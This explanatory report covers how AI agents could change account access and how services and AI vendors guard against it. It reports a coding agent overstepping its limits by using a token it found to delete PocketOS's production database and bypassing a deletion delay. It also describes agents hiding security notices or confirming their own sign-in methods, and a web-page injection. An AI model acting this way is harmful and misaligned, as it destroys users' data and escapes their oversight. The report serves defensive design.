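Google uses longer periods. A new recovery phone number may not take effect for up to seven days, although a user with a trusted passkey or security key may be able to shorten the wait. A new recovery contact has to accept the invitation and then wait seven days before they can help with recovery.

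Google also delays recovery requests from people who claim to be locked out. Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed* puts the wait at a few hours to several days, depending on the risk, and accounts with two-step verification may wait longer. The owner can deny the request in the meantime. If Google decides after the delay that the request is genuine, it emails a reset link that expires after seven days, according to Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*. A similar delay at Instagram would have given owners a chance to object before the intruder set a password, as long as the warning went to the address already on the account.

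Google also protects settings that an attacker could use to hide a warning. According to staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, Google requires proof of identity for "sensitive actions", including adding a forwarding address and creating or modifying a Gmail filter. If Google can't verify the user, it may block the action for seven days, after which the user can go ahead even without verification.

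This rule might not stop an agent on the user's own computer. Users can prove their identity through a device already signed in to the account, and the agent may be working on one. The user still has to respond if Google sends the request to their phone, but the check adds little protection if the agent can respond on the computer.

### Old recovery details and warnings

Google's other main protection is that it may still send codes to the old recovery details for seven days after a change. This helps the owner against an agent if the codes go to a phone that the agent can't read. But if they go to a mailbox that the agent manages, the agent can read them too, and may file or delete the message before the owner sees it.

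Google also disables sign-in methods that it finds suspicious and notifies the user. If the user doesn't confirm within 30 days that they added the method, Google deletes it. Not responding therefore leads to the safer result, unlike with the new recovery phone number, which takes effect if nobody objects.

That difference matters once an agent can hide a message. The table shows what each protection does if the owner never responds, and what an agent that controls the session and the inbox could change.

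| Protection | Result if the owner does nothing | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's security delay | The old setting stays | Start the change, but not pass the face or fingerprint checks |
| Google's wait for a new recovery phone | The new number takes effect | Hide the warning until the wait is over |
| Google's codes to old recovery details | The old route closes after seven days | Hide the warning, and read the codes if they go to its inbox |
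| Google's removal of a suspicious sign-in method | Google deletes the method | Keep the method only by confirming it |

The last row has a gap. An agent that added the sign-in method might also confirm it, perhaps because it treats the warning as an obstacle to its task. Google could close this gap by accepting the confirmation only from a device or through a check that the agent can't use.

Notices are the most common protection. NIST's current digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, require a service to notify the account holder after an account recovery and when someone adds a new authenticator. US federal agencies must follow the guidelines, but private companies such as Meta can choose whether to. These notices are useful because they don't depend on the agent's honesty or its final summary. But the service's duty ends once it sends the message, and an agent that tidies the inbox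 can then archive it as routine mail.

When a recovery email is changed, the service should send its warning to the addresses that were on the account beforehand, because a warning sent only to the new address goes to whoever made the change. Preferably it should also alert a phone, so that one agent is less likely to control every channel. Google's recovery contacts can't be a backup for this, since they don't receive the user's security alerts.

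A service can easily rely too much on its messages arriving. In a notice to Instagram users, Meta says that if they haven't received an email about Facebook or a notification in Threads, their connected accounts weren't affected. That is reasonable for people who read all their own mail, but if an agent sorts someone's inbox, an email may seem to be missing only because the agent has put it somewhere else. A status page inside the account, showing the current recovery details and when they last changed, would be a better place to check.

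### Whether people act on security notices

Even a notice that reaches the owner is useful only if the owner understands it and responds. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2024), Philipp Markert and colleagues studied how people respond to the messages that services send after an unusual login, which typically give the time, place and device. Some participants received a notice about their own login, and others received one about a login that appeared to come from an attacker. Participants could identify legitimate logins but needed more support to stop malicious ones.

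People whose agents use their accounts would probably find it harder to notice unwanted activity. A login notice helps the owner spot something unfamiliar, such as a city they have never visited. An agent in the owner's browser shares the owner's device and location, so these details look normal. If the owner was already logged in, there is no new login and the service may send no notice. The owner may also remember giving the agent a task on that site and assume the notice is about that task.

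The Instagram case provides only anecdotes about how people respond to warnings. Wong received several messages about attempts to reset her password, and someone still changed it without her knowledge. A reader who commented on Krebs's article had received emails from Instagram about trouble logging in, concluded that someone was trying to get in, and turned on multi-factor authentication. According to Meta, that would have kept an intruder out. The warnings were similar, and neither person could have learned from them that the company's own assistant was the weak point.

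Late notices further limit what people can do. Meta discovered the abuse on 31 May, more than six weeks after the first takeovers it knows of. It began sending security alerts in the following days, and its fuller explanation to users is dated 12 June. The Maine filing lists 19 June as the date Meta notified consumers. Someone who lost an account in April could still follow the advice to choose a new password, but by then an intruder had had weeks to read the messages.

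A useful notice about an access change would name the setting, show the old and new values where these aren't secret, and let the owner undo the change without logging in with the new password. A specific message such as "Your recovery email changed from your work address to an address ending in example.com" is easier for the owner to recognise than a vague one such as "We noticed activity on your account". The undo link would need protection from the agent, which might otherwise open it while processing the mail.

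The company that makes the agent can also forbid it to delete, archive or mark as read any message about a password, recovery setting or new login, and enforce the rule in the software that connects the agent to the mailbox. That software would have to recognise the messages, and it would miss some. It is simpler for the user to choose a recovery address and phone that the agent can never access. The service's warnings and codes then go where only the user can read or delete them.

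## The PocketOS deletion and the token an agent found

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, had left an access token in a file that its coding agent could read. On 24 April 2026 the agent used the token to delete the company's live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data about two days later.

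The agent could delete the data only by using a credential that nobody had given it for the task. It didn't change any logins, so this was not an access change. But an agent that uses credentials it wasn't given can reach settings its user never meant it to touch, including ones that control who has access.

### From a test environment to the live database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the day after the deletion. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them.

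There it ran into what Crane calls a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. It needed a token to access Railway, so it looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single command to delete the volume through Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, and Railway deleted it immediately. The volume held the production database, which contained customers' real reservations.

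It is less clear how a repair in staging reached production, and neither Crane nor Railway fully explains it. Staging and production may have shared a volume identifier, in which case the agent's command, which gave the volume but no environment, might have applied to both. This is a guess from code in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier article by Mahmoud Abdelwahab on Railway's engineering blog. The code, which handles deletions from the dashboard, Railway's website for customers, looks up a disk by both its volume and environment identifiers.

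### What the token was for and what it could do

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He writes that Railway never warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that he wouldn't have stored it if he had known. Railway largely accepts this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's reply to the incident, Abdelwahab explains that the token had access to the whole account, the widest scope Railway offers, and concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which type to pick.

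Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a better token was available. Crane claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed". According to Railway's *Public API*, a customer can limit a token to one workspace, or to one environment within a project. So Crane was wrong that tokens can't be limited by environment, and a token for staging alone should not have reached the live database.

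But Crane needed a token for managing domains, presumably including those of the live service. Railway's ordinary API tokens, unlike its OAuth tokens, restrict where the holder can act but not which actions it can take, so a token that worked in production might still have been able to delete the volume. In 2025 a user asked for tokens without destructive powers (bfkazmierczak, in *Feature Request*) and got no reply. In August 2026, when dimau asked for a read-only token to give to an agent, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, the accepted answer on Railway's forum was that none existed. Crane has the better case on one narrow point, that he could not easily have made a token that only managed domains.

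### Holding a credential is not permission to use it

Abdelwahab writes that the agent's request was authenticated and that Railway honoured it as it would any script's. A service that accepts access tokens normally checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the action, but not who is presenting the token or whether its owner wants the action done.

Permission to use a token comes from its owner and is usually much narrower than the token's scope. An office worker who finds a colleague's keycard in a drawer isn't entitled to enter the server room just because the card opens it. PocketOS issued the token for changing domains and gave the agent a task in staging. Neither decision authorised anyone to delete a production volume, although the token's scope allowed it.

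The distinction is harder to apply to credentials that developers leave for their tools on purpose. Many projects keep the password for a test database in a settings file, and an agent told to run the tests has to use it. Asking for approval every time would be tedious and would protect very little. A reasonable test is whether someone set the credential aside for this kind of task and whether the action fits that purpose. The agent's use of the PocketOS token fails both parts. If the user had asked the agent to add a domain, using the same token from the same file would have been fine.

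The agent often can't tell what a credential is for, because a token is a string of characters and its label may be only "Railway". In that case the agent should ask, because trying the token would show only what the service allows.

### The outage and the recovery

News reports often say the crisis lasted 30 hours. The figure comes from Crane's post, where he wrote that more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It is the time between the deletion and his post rather than the length of the outage.

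The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. By the time he posted, PocketOS was running again from a three-month-old backup, so the software itself was down for less than the 30 hours, but reservations and new customer accounts from those three months were still missing.

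Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post with the same news dated Monday 27 April, which may only reflect a different time zone. On either date, PocketOS had been without its recent data for roughly two days or slightly more. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

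Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restoration took 30 minutes, which Cooper counts from when the two connected. Most of the two days therefore passed before the repair began. Crane's post is inconsistent about this period. Crane alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes his reply that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but later in the post complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

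The accounts also conflict on what happened to the backups. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so both were destroyed. Railway's *Backups* still warns customers that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", which supports his account. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies in case of a disaster such as a fire at a data centre. Cooper told ABC News that Railway has both kinds but didn't specify which one his staff used. PocketOS couldn't restore either copy without Railway's help, so the difference mattered little that weekend, but other customers need to know whether the backups they schedule themselves would survive a deletion.

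### Which changes would have prevented the loss

Four things had to go wrong for PocketOS to lose its data. The table covers what would have happened if just one had been different.

| What went wrong | What could have been different | Would this alone have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume with a token it had found | It stops at the credential mismatch and reports it | Yes, but the token stays in the file for the next agent |
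| The token covered the whole account | The token can only change domains | Yes, unless the agent finds a broader one |
| Railway deleted the volume without confirmation | A person has to approve the deletion on a separate device | Yes, if that person understands the request and refuses |
| Railway kept the backups with the data | PocketOS has a recent copy that the token can't reach | No, the live database still goes down, but PocketOS loses only the data added since the copy |

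Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as approval by text message. He also complains that nobody had to type "DELETE", but that check would be weaker because an agent can type the word as easily as it can send the command.

Railway's dashboard already had stronger protection. According to Abdelwahab's earlier article, only administrators can make destructive changes there, and they must pass a second-factor check if one is set up. Railway then emails the administrators and waits 48 hours before destroying the volume. The agent avoided the wait by calling what Cooper describes as a legacy endpoint, an older entry point to the API that lacked the delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that volumes deleted through the API can now also be restored for 48 hours.

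That delay would not have stopped the agent, but it would have let Crane, who noticed the deletion within minutes, undo it himself. A delay is probably the best single remedy for deletions because it requires no judgement from the model.

A delay on deleting volumes does much less for other uses of the same token. It doesn't cover database password resets, for example, which Railway's API also allows. A narrower token limits every use at once, so for access changes, the scope of the credential matters more than the undo period.

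The backups need a separate credential as well as a separate location. Customers can manage backups through Railway's API, so a token for the whole account might be able to delete copies on another volume too. Railway's off-site copies were useful because the agent's command could not reach them.

Crane and Cooper each place most of the blame on others. Crane's post is mostly about the failures of Cursor and Railway, with little on PocketOS's decision to keep a powerful token in an ordinary file. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token caused the deletion, but acknowledged that the endpoint lacked the delay. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

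Nobody had asked for a deletion, but the agent carried one out on the live system. PocketOS and Railway could each have contained the mistake, but the agent still made it. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, goes too far when it blames the architecture around the model and concludes that the model itself "didn't fail". That conclusion is also convenient for ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents.

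### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent began by quoting one of the project's rules, an expletive-laden instruction never to guess. It then wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession, and much of the press coverage quoted it.

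A language model writes such an answer from the text it has been given, which in this case apparently included the rules, some record of the deletion and a demand for an explanation. A story about an agent that broke its rules is the natural way to continue that text, whether or not it describes what led to the command. Another model given the same text and told that it had deleted the database could have written much the same confession, even though it hadn't deleted anything.

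ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the confession came from the original session or a new one. In a new session, the model would have had only the information Crane gave it. Even in the original session, it would have written the explanation after the event, and that explanation may not match the process that produced the command.

Some of the agent's statements can be checked. The session log would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the command. It is harder to establish whether the agent "guessed", unless it wrote down that assumption before sending the command. Such a note would be better evidence than an apology written afterwards, although it could also be incomplete.

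The confession also overstates how clearly the rules applied. The system rule it quotes bans destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command. Whoever wrote the rule would clearly have objected to the deletion, but the agent did not break the rule as written.

Futurism warned early on that Crane's account relied heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. This makes the agent's motive less certain than the events, because Railway independently confirms the command, the type of token and the deletion. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent saw deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's servers would have recorded the request but not the agent's reasons, so Abdelwahab's claim about the motive probably repeats Crane's account and doesn't corroborate it.

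The uncertainty affects which remedy to choose. If the agent mistook production for staging, clearer labels might have prevented the deletion. If it tended to remove any obstacle to its task, labels would have helped less, and it might have deleted something else. A rule that takes effect before the agent starts looking for a workaround would help in either case.

### Stop and report on an authentication error

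The case suggests that an agent should stop and report an authentication error rather than look for another credential. This rule only requires the agent to recognise that a credential has failed, not to know whether a volume belongs to staging or whether a command is reversible.

The rule should cover refusals for lack of permission as well as failed logins. It should also cover a mismatch the agent notices in a settings file, since Crane doesn't say whether any service had rejected a login. The agent may try the same credential again after a network fault, or let a program renew an expired token the way its owner set up. The agent may not take a token from another file, create a new one or switch to a different account. Its report should give the service, the action it was attempting and the credential's label, but never the secret.

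When Railway's API denies a request, it can return the code for a successful web request and list the failure inside the reply as "INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR". Only the accompanying message, "Not Authorized", shows that the request was refused. An agent that checks only the codes might conclude that the deletion had worked or that the server had crashed.

People often swap credentials when they troubleshoot. In the thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway user, brezzy1337, couldn't delete a service through the API and tried a second token before asking for help. A Railway employee explained that the failing token was an OAuth token, which needs an administrator's permission to delete, and that a personal token would bypass this check. That advice was useful for someone who owned the account, but an agent searching the web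 for the same error could find the thread and treat it as instructions.

Writing the rule into the agent's prompt is therefore only a start. On Railway's forum, dimau was advised to tell the agent to ask before any destructive action, but PocketOS already had written rules that didn't prevent the deletion. Companies also need to keep unneeded tokens out of files the agent can read. Software outside the model can enforce part of the rule, as Claude Code's automated checks do when they block a search for credentials. Railway offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. Abdelwahab claims that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but an agent that can still read an old token in a forgotten file can bypass the connection and call the API directly.

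The rule mainly hinders unattended work, and most credential errors are probably mundane. For example, suppose a developer starts an agent at eleven at night and a test-server token expires ten minutes later. Under the rule, the agent reports the error and the developer finds an unfinished job in the morning, even if a working token was in the next folder and using it would have done no harm.

If agents stop too often, users may also give them one powerful credential at the start to avoid interruptions, which would recreate the conditions at PocketOS. Agents should instead test the logins they expect to need while the user is still at the keyboard. The user can then renew an expired token or name a specific alternative for the night. If a login still fails later, the agent can send an alert and continue any work that doesn't depend on it, such as editing local code.

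## OpenAI's confirmation rules for computer use

OpenAI publishes a list of risky actions for developers who build computer-use agents on its models, including actions that involve passwords, sharing settings and API keys. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer use* sorts these actions into three levels. At the first level, called a hand-off, the user performs the step. At the second, the agent needs the user's confirmation every time, even if the user asked for the change at the start. At the third, permission in the user's first message is enough.

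| Level | Access changes and credentials | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | The final step of changing a password | Getting past a paywall or a browser's warning about an insecure site |
| Confirmation every time | Account permissions, sharing settings, and persistent access such as API keys; system security settings and the computer's own password | Deleting data, sending messages, making payments, installing software |
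| Prior approval | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; accepting browser permission prompts | Uploading, moving or renaming files; accepting "are you sure?" warnings |

If prior approval is missing or unclear, the agent has to ask just before it acts. These rules would have required Hatch to leave the last step of the password change to the tester.

The list is advice to outside developers and doesn't describe every OpenAI product. In June, OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for a desktop feature of its Codex app, said the agent can't authenticate as the computer's administrator, approve its security and privacy prompts, or operate terminal apps or Codex itself. For account and credential settings, OpenAI only told users to stay present. Codex "may" ask before sensitive actions, which doesn't guarantee that it will ask every time. Users can also choose "Always allow" for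 an app. If they choose it for a browser, the agent can work in any account they are signed in to there.

### What changed by December

By November, OpenAI had replaced the list in its main guide with four short safety controls and a link to a separate page on confirmation and consent. That page still had the same three levels on 5 December, with every item unchanged. But a developer who reads only the main guide now learns less about access changes. In the four controls, OpenAI asks for confirmation of purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse. In June it had also told developers to think about "changing access to data".

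The larger change is that the December page begins its guidance on confirmation by telling developers to apply the rules in their own application. OpenAI adds that "the model's request to act is not user permission" and that instructions to the model don't replace checks in software. The June version already treated confirmation as part of product design, but much of its detail was sample text for the model's instructions.

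When the model requests several clicks at once, the developer's program should stop before the first one that needs confirmation. This is harder when the model writes scripts to operate the screen, which OpenAI recommends that developers allow with its GPT-6 Astra model, because one script can click through a whole settings page. The program therefore has to check permissions inside the functions that the script uses.

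OpenAI provides demonstration code that prints each script and runs it only if a person types "yes". The company calls this conservative, but it suits programmers better than households, because few people who share a budget file could find the line in a page of Python that lets anyone with the link open the file.

The new page also covers refusals. If the user declines, then before the model continues, the program must tell it which actions ran and which didn't. Otherwise, if an agent had removed an old forwarding address and the user then refused the new one, the model might report that nothing had changed.

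### Whose words count as permission

OpenAI accepts only the user's own instructions as permission. Web pages, emails, chats and calendar invitations don't count, however urgent they look, and neither does text that the user pastes into the request. If Ana writes "please make me an editor" and the owner pastes her email with the words "can you deal with this?", the agent still doesn't know whether the owner has agreed to make her an editor.

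This rule would have stopped the attack in Hossen's experiment if the agents had followed it, because the claim about an "access review" came from a web page. The rule helps less when an agent mistakes someone else for its user, as one did in *Agents of Chaos* after a researcher copied the owner's display name.

Under a related rule, the agent must never guess or make up passwords, one-time codes or API keys, and may use only values that the user has provided or explicitly authorised. This would prevent an agent from inventing a new password and leaving the user only to press Save. It arguably also prohibits the PocketOS agent's use of the token it found. But Crane had put that token in a file the agent could read, so a lenient reader might say he had "provided" it. OpenAI could remove the doubt by requiring the user to have provided the value for the current task.

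### When to ask and what to include

OpenAI wants the agent to finish as much safe work as it can and ask immediately before the risky step. A question at the start would be vague. If the user wants to share a budget with Ana, for example, the agent may not know which of two Anas the user means, or who can already open the file, until it opens the sharing window.

Sensitive data is an exception because OpenAI counts typing it into a form as sending it. A website can read a field before anyone presses Submit. OpenAI lists contact information as sensitive data, so an agent should ask before typing a new recovery address unless the user has already approved that specific use.

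An agent may ask the user to confirm several risky actions at once if they are imminent and well defined. For example, it may ask to "add Ana and Ben as viewers", but not to "add Ana and fix any other sharing problems", because nobody yet knows what the second part involves.

When the agent asks for confirmation, it must explain the action, the risk and how it will apply the change. If the action involves sensitive data, the agent must also name the data, the recipient and the reason.

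### Access changes missing from the list

OpenAI doesn't mention recovery emails, second factors, mail forwarding or connected apps. The table lists the confirmation level each seems to fall under and the level that would fit the risk better.

| Access change | Closest item in the list | Level on a plain reading | Level that fits the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a recovery email | Account permissions or persistent access | Confirmation every time | Hand-off |
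| Adding or turning off a second factor | Account permissions | Confirmation every time, with real doubt | Hand-off |
| Forwarding mail to another address | Persistent access | Confirmation every time | Confirmation every time |
| Connecting an outside app | Persistent access, like an API key | Confirmation every time | Confirmation every time |

The recovery email is the most serious omission. OpenAI presumably requires a hand-off for passwords because whoever sets the password controls the account. A recovery address gives almost the same control, though more slowly. If an agent replaced the address, it would still have to hand over the final step of a password reset, but anyone else who could read the new mailbox could complete the reset themselves.

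Second factors are the hardest to classify because the list covers security settings on the local computer but has no matching item for online accounts. A second factor could count as a "website safety barrier", which would require a hand-off, but OpenAI's examples are obstacles to browsing. A hand-off is the better choice for adding a second factor too, because many services display a secret during setup that is used to generate all later codes, and an agent working from screenshots would see it.

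The main risk with mail forwarding is that the agent doesn't recognise it as a change to access. If a user asks it to "make sure my accountant gets the invoices", it might create a filter that forwards every future message with an attachment. The agent may treat this as sorting the inbox, which resembles moving files and so needs only prior approval.

Connected apps have a similar problem because a "Sign in with Google" button can log the user in and also let the site read their files. Prior approval is enough for the login, so the agent may click through the consent screen, but it should stop if the screen lists anything beyond the user's basic identity.

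Some of the listed items are also unclear. OpenAI doesn't explain why the computer's own password needs only a confirmation when any other password requires a hand-off. Prior approval covers "are you sure?" warnings, which services often show before making a file public, but permission to dismiss the warning shouldn't count as permission to publish the file.

OpenAI's rules for sharing partly conflict. The main list requires confirmation every time. But in its sample instructions for the model, OpenAI counts document sharing as transmission and accepts "narrow, specific consent" in the first message before some kinds of transmission. A user who wrote "share the budget with Ana as a viewer" has arguably given that consent. Asking again is worthwhile if the question includes something the user hasn't seen, such as Ana's full email address or the current sharing list. Otherwise it may seem pointless,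 and people who see too many prompts may stop reading them.

### A model confirmation for the shared budget

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for a browser agent it released that January, shows two brief, early examples of confirmations. In one, the agent has drafted an email requesting a password reset and asks whether to send it. In the other, it has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them. Both questions name the action, but neither mentions a risk or a way to undo it.

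A fuller confirmation for the household budget could read:

> Only you can open "Household budget" in your Google Drive now. I'm about to add Ana Ruiz (ana.ruiz@example.com) as a viewer, which will let her read and download it but not edit it. Link access will stay restricted. You can remove her access later by opening Share and selecting her role, but she could still keep a copy. Should I go ahead?

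The full address lets the owner notice if the file is about to be shared with the wrong Ana. The line about the link rules out the shortcut of opening the file to anyone with the link. Ideally, software would copy the current values from the sharing window, because the model might reproduce them incorrectly.

The matching line in the agent's final report could read:

> I added ana.ruiz@example.com to "Household budget" as a viewer. Before that, only you had access. I reopened the sharing list and found no other changes. You can undo this by opening Share, selecting Ana's role and removing her access.

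The same format works for a recovery email or a forwarding rule. For a password or key, the agent should leave out both the old and new values.

### Disclosure before and after a change

A confirmation lets the user prevent a change, but it describes only what the agent intends to do. If the user approves adding Ana as a viewer and the agent then selects "Editor", the confirmation is now misleading, though it was accurate when the user read it. Only a report based on the saved setting would reveal the mistake.

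A report after the change can describe the real outcome, but it comes too late to stop a stranger from copying a public file. The user should therefore get both a confirmation request and a report when a change gives someone new access. A report alone may be enough when the user has asked the agent to close a public link, since this gives nobody new access and the owner can reopen the link. OpenAI's list, however, requires confirmation for any change to sharing settings.

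OpenAI's confirmation rules deal almost entirely with what happens before an action. In its main guide, OpenAI tells developers to check the saved result before reporting success, but the rules don't require the agent to list the access changes it made. This omission matters most when the user has approved actions in advance, because the agent may then log in to a site and share the user's location with it without prompting the user for either action. In that case, the user can learn about them only from the final report.

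A good report would also include changes the user completed in a hand-off, failed attempts, and any change whose result the agent couldn't verify. Unrequested access changes should come first, because a user who sees that the task succeeded may not read further. The service may send its own notice, but that notice may go to a mailbox the agent manages.

### Rules at Google, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft

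Google's *Computer use*, a guide to building agents on its Gemini models, describes seven safety categories, including payments, account creation and data modification. None is specifically for passwords, recovery settings or second factors. Data modification covers data sharing as well as file changes and deletion. Developers can turn some categories off, and in Google's example they turn off data modification so that an agent can archive old log files. The agent might then also share files without a check.

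Google also offers a sample instruction for the model. It is stricter than OpenAI's list about logins, since the agent must ask before logging in to any account. The agent must also ask before sharing files with a third party or managing passwords saved in the browser. But under the instruction, the agent should proceed with anything that isn't listed. A new recovery email isn't listed, so an agent that followed the text literally could set one without asking.

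Anthropic addresses connected apps more directly. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers Anthropic's browser extension, treats "granting authorizations" as a protected action, so Claude asks first even if the user has chosen to always allow actions on that site. Modifying "permissions settings" also requires explicit permission. Anthropic defines neither phrase. Approving an outside app is clearly an authorisation, and a file's sharing list is probably a permissions setting. Setting a recovery email may fall under neither phrase, although typing the address could count as entering sensitive information, which also needs permission.

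Anthropic separately prohibits some actions altogether, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. Changing a password isn't among them, so Claude can apparently do that with permission.

xAI's agent, Grok Bot, asks for consent with an approval card that shows the proposed action and its inputs. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, last updated on 23 November 2026, some cards warn that an action "changes sign-in or security settings". That description is broad enough to cover the recovery emails and second factors that OpenAI leaves out. In a sample request, the user tells the bot to show the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact before it asks for approval.

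Many cards also have an "Always allow" button, which creates a standing permission for similar actions. xAI doesn't specify whether a card with the sign-in warning can have this button. If it can, a user who clicks it for one password change might unintentionally approve the next. Users can guard against this by writing an "Ask first" rule for passwords and recovery details, which overrides any saved permission.

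Grok Bot can fill in saved passwords without showing them to the model. For passkeys and approvals on another device, it gives the user control of the computer. These handoffs are for signing in, and xAI doesn't mention one for changing a password.

In the team version, the wrong person may approve a change in access. Teammates can use the apps and files that the bot's owner has connected, and each teammate answers the approval cards for their own requests. If Ana asks a colleague's Team Bot to make her an editor of a file it can manage, the card may go to Ana. xAI warns owners to add only files and keys that they are happy for everyone to use, but an owner who is happy for Ana to read a file may not want her to change who else can open it. Approval cards for access changes should go to the owner.

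Microsoft's draft code of conduct is more general. Its AI division published the draft on 14 September 2026 and based it on the idea that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the division, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

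The code governs how Microsoft's models should behave, so it is closer to an instruction to a model than to a software check. Any protection it gives a user's account depends on the model following it.

### How often a model remembers to ask

The Operator system card reports that OpenAI tested an early model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. At that rate, if each miss were independent, an agent that took ten actions needing confirmation would fail to ask at least once 57% of the time. Misses probably cluster in certain kinds of action, though, and the published average doesn't show whether access changes were among them.

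OpenAI also gave the model 100 typical tasks without safeguards and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The company estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

These results are dated, since Operator ran on a model derived from GPT-4o, but they still illustrate the limits of a rule that the model itself has to apply. Operator had a second safeguard that didn't depend on the model applying a rule. On some sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator paused whenever the user left the page or became inactive.

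### Instructions and software checks

Most of the current products combine instructions to the model with checks outside it. The table shows how each outside check can disappear.

| Product | Instructions to the model | Check outside the model | How a user or developer can lose the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer tools | Sample text on consent, timing and sensitive data | Mostly left to the developer | The developer doesn't build it |
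| Google's Gemini API | Sample text listing when to ask | A safety system marks actions as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked | The developer disables a category or ignores the mark |
| Anthropic's Claude in Chrome | Rules on prohibited and protected actions | Permission prompts, or a safety review of each action | The user selects "Skip all approvals" |
| xAI's Grok Bot | Limits that the user writes in the request | Auto Review, which uses a model to decide when to show a card | The user turns it off, unless an administrator requires it |

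Anthropic's guide is unclear about whether Claude asks before granting authorisations in "Skip all approvals" mode. Anthropic writes that Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode and that nothing checks its actions automatically, but also that Claude needs explicit permission to grant authorisations in every mode. Perhaps the software doesn't prompt the user but Claude is still instructed to ask, or perhaps a clear request from the user counts as permission. Until Anthropic explains, it is safer to assume that no software will stop an unwanted authorisation in this mode.

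Developers can also remove a check by copying sample code. When Google's safety system requires confirmation, the developer's program is supposed to ask the user. The sample function in Google's guide prints the warning and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is clearly a placeholder, but a program that kept it would approve every flagged action.

OpenAI's computer tool can similarly attach a safety check to an action that looks sensitive, and the developer's program must acknowledge the check before the action takes effect. Steel, which provides browsers for agents, publishes starter code that acknowledges all these checks automatically, but its *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* tells developers to change this setting before real use. OpenAI's own first example takes the safer approach of stopping when a check appears.

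Two other examples in OpenAI's guide show how precise a software check can be. In one, an agent creates a visitor badge for someone called Mira, and the program lets the agent type only that name in one specific field and press one specific button. In the other, the agent clicks a button to reveal a parcel's pickup details. The program checks the button's position again immediately before the click because the page may have changed after approval.

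A developer could combine the two for the household budget. Just before the final click, the program would compare the address and role in the sharing window with those the owner approved, and block the click if the role had changed to "Editor".

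## Claude Code's approval prompts and automated checks

An approval prompt protects an account only if the user reads it, and many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seem to have stopped reading them. The agent originally asked for approval before most commands and file edits. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic therefore made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

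Anthropic has since extended the default to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In late October it began rolling out auto mode in most of its other Claude apps. In Claude Science, one of those apps, auto mode also covers connectors, which link the agent to outside services. A check built for programmers' commands may therefore soon be used to decide on access changes for people who don't use a command line.

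### Why users approve almost everything

Users reject 3% of Claude's requests for individual permissions, but when Claude presents a plan for a whole task before starting, they reject 39% of those plans. This difference is better evidence that users are careless with individual requests than the 97% approval rate alone. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, such as running a project's tests, so an attentive user would approve most of it too.

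The comparison isn't perfect, because a plan is a draft and a user may reject one only to add a step. But a plan is also easier to judge, since it describes the work in ordinary language, while a typical prompt shows a line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts with a raw command on one line are the most common kind in current products and the least informative.

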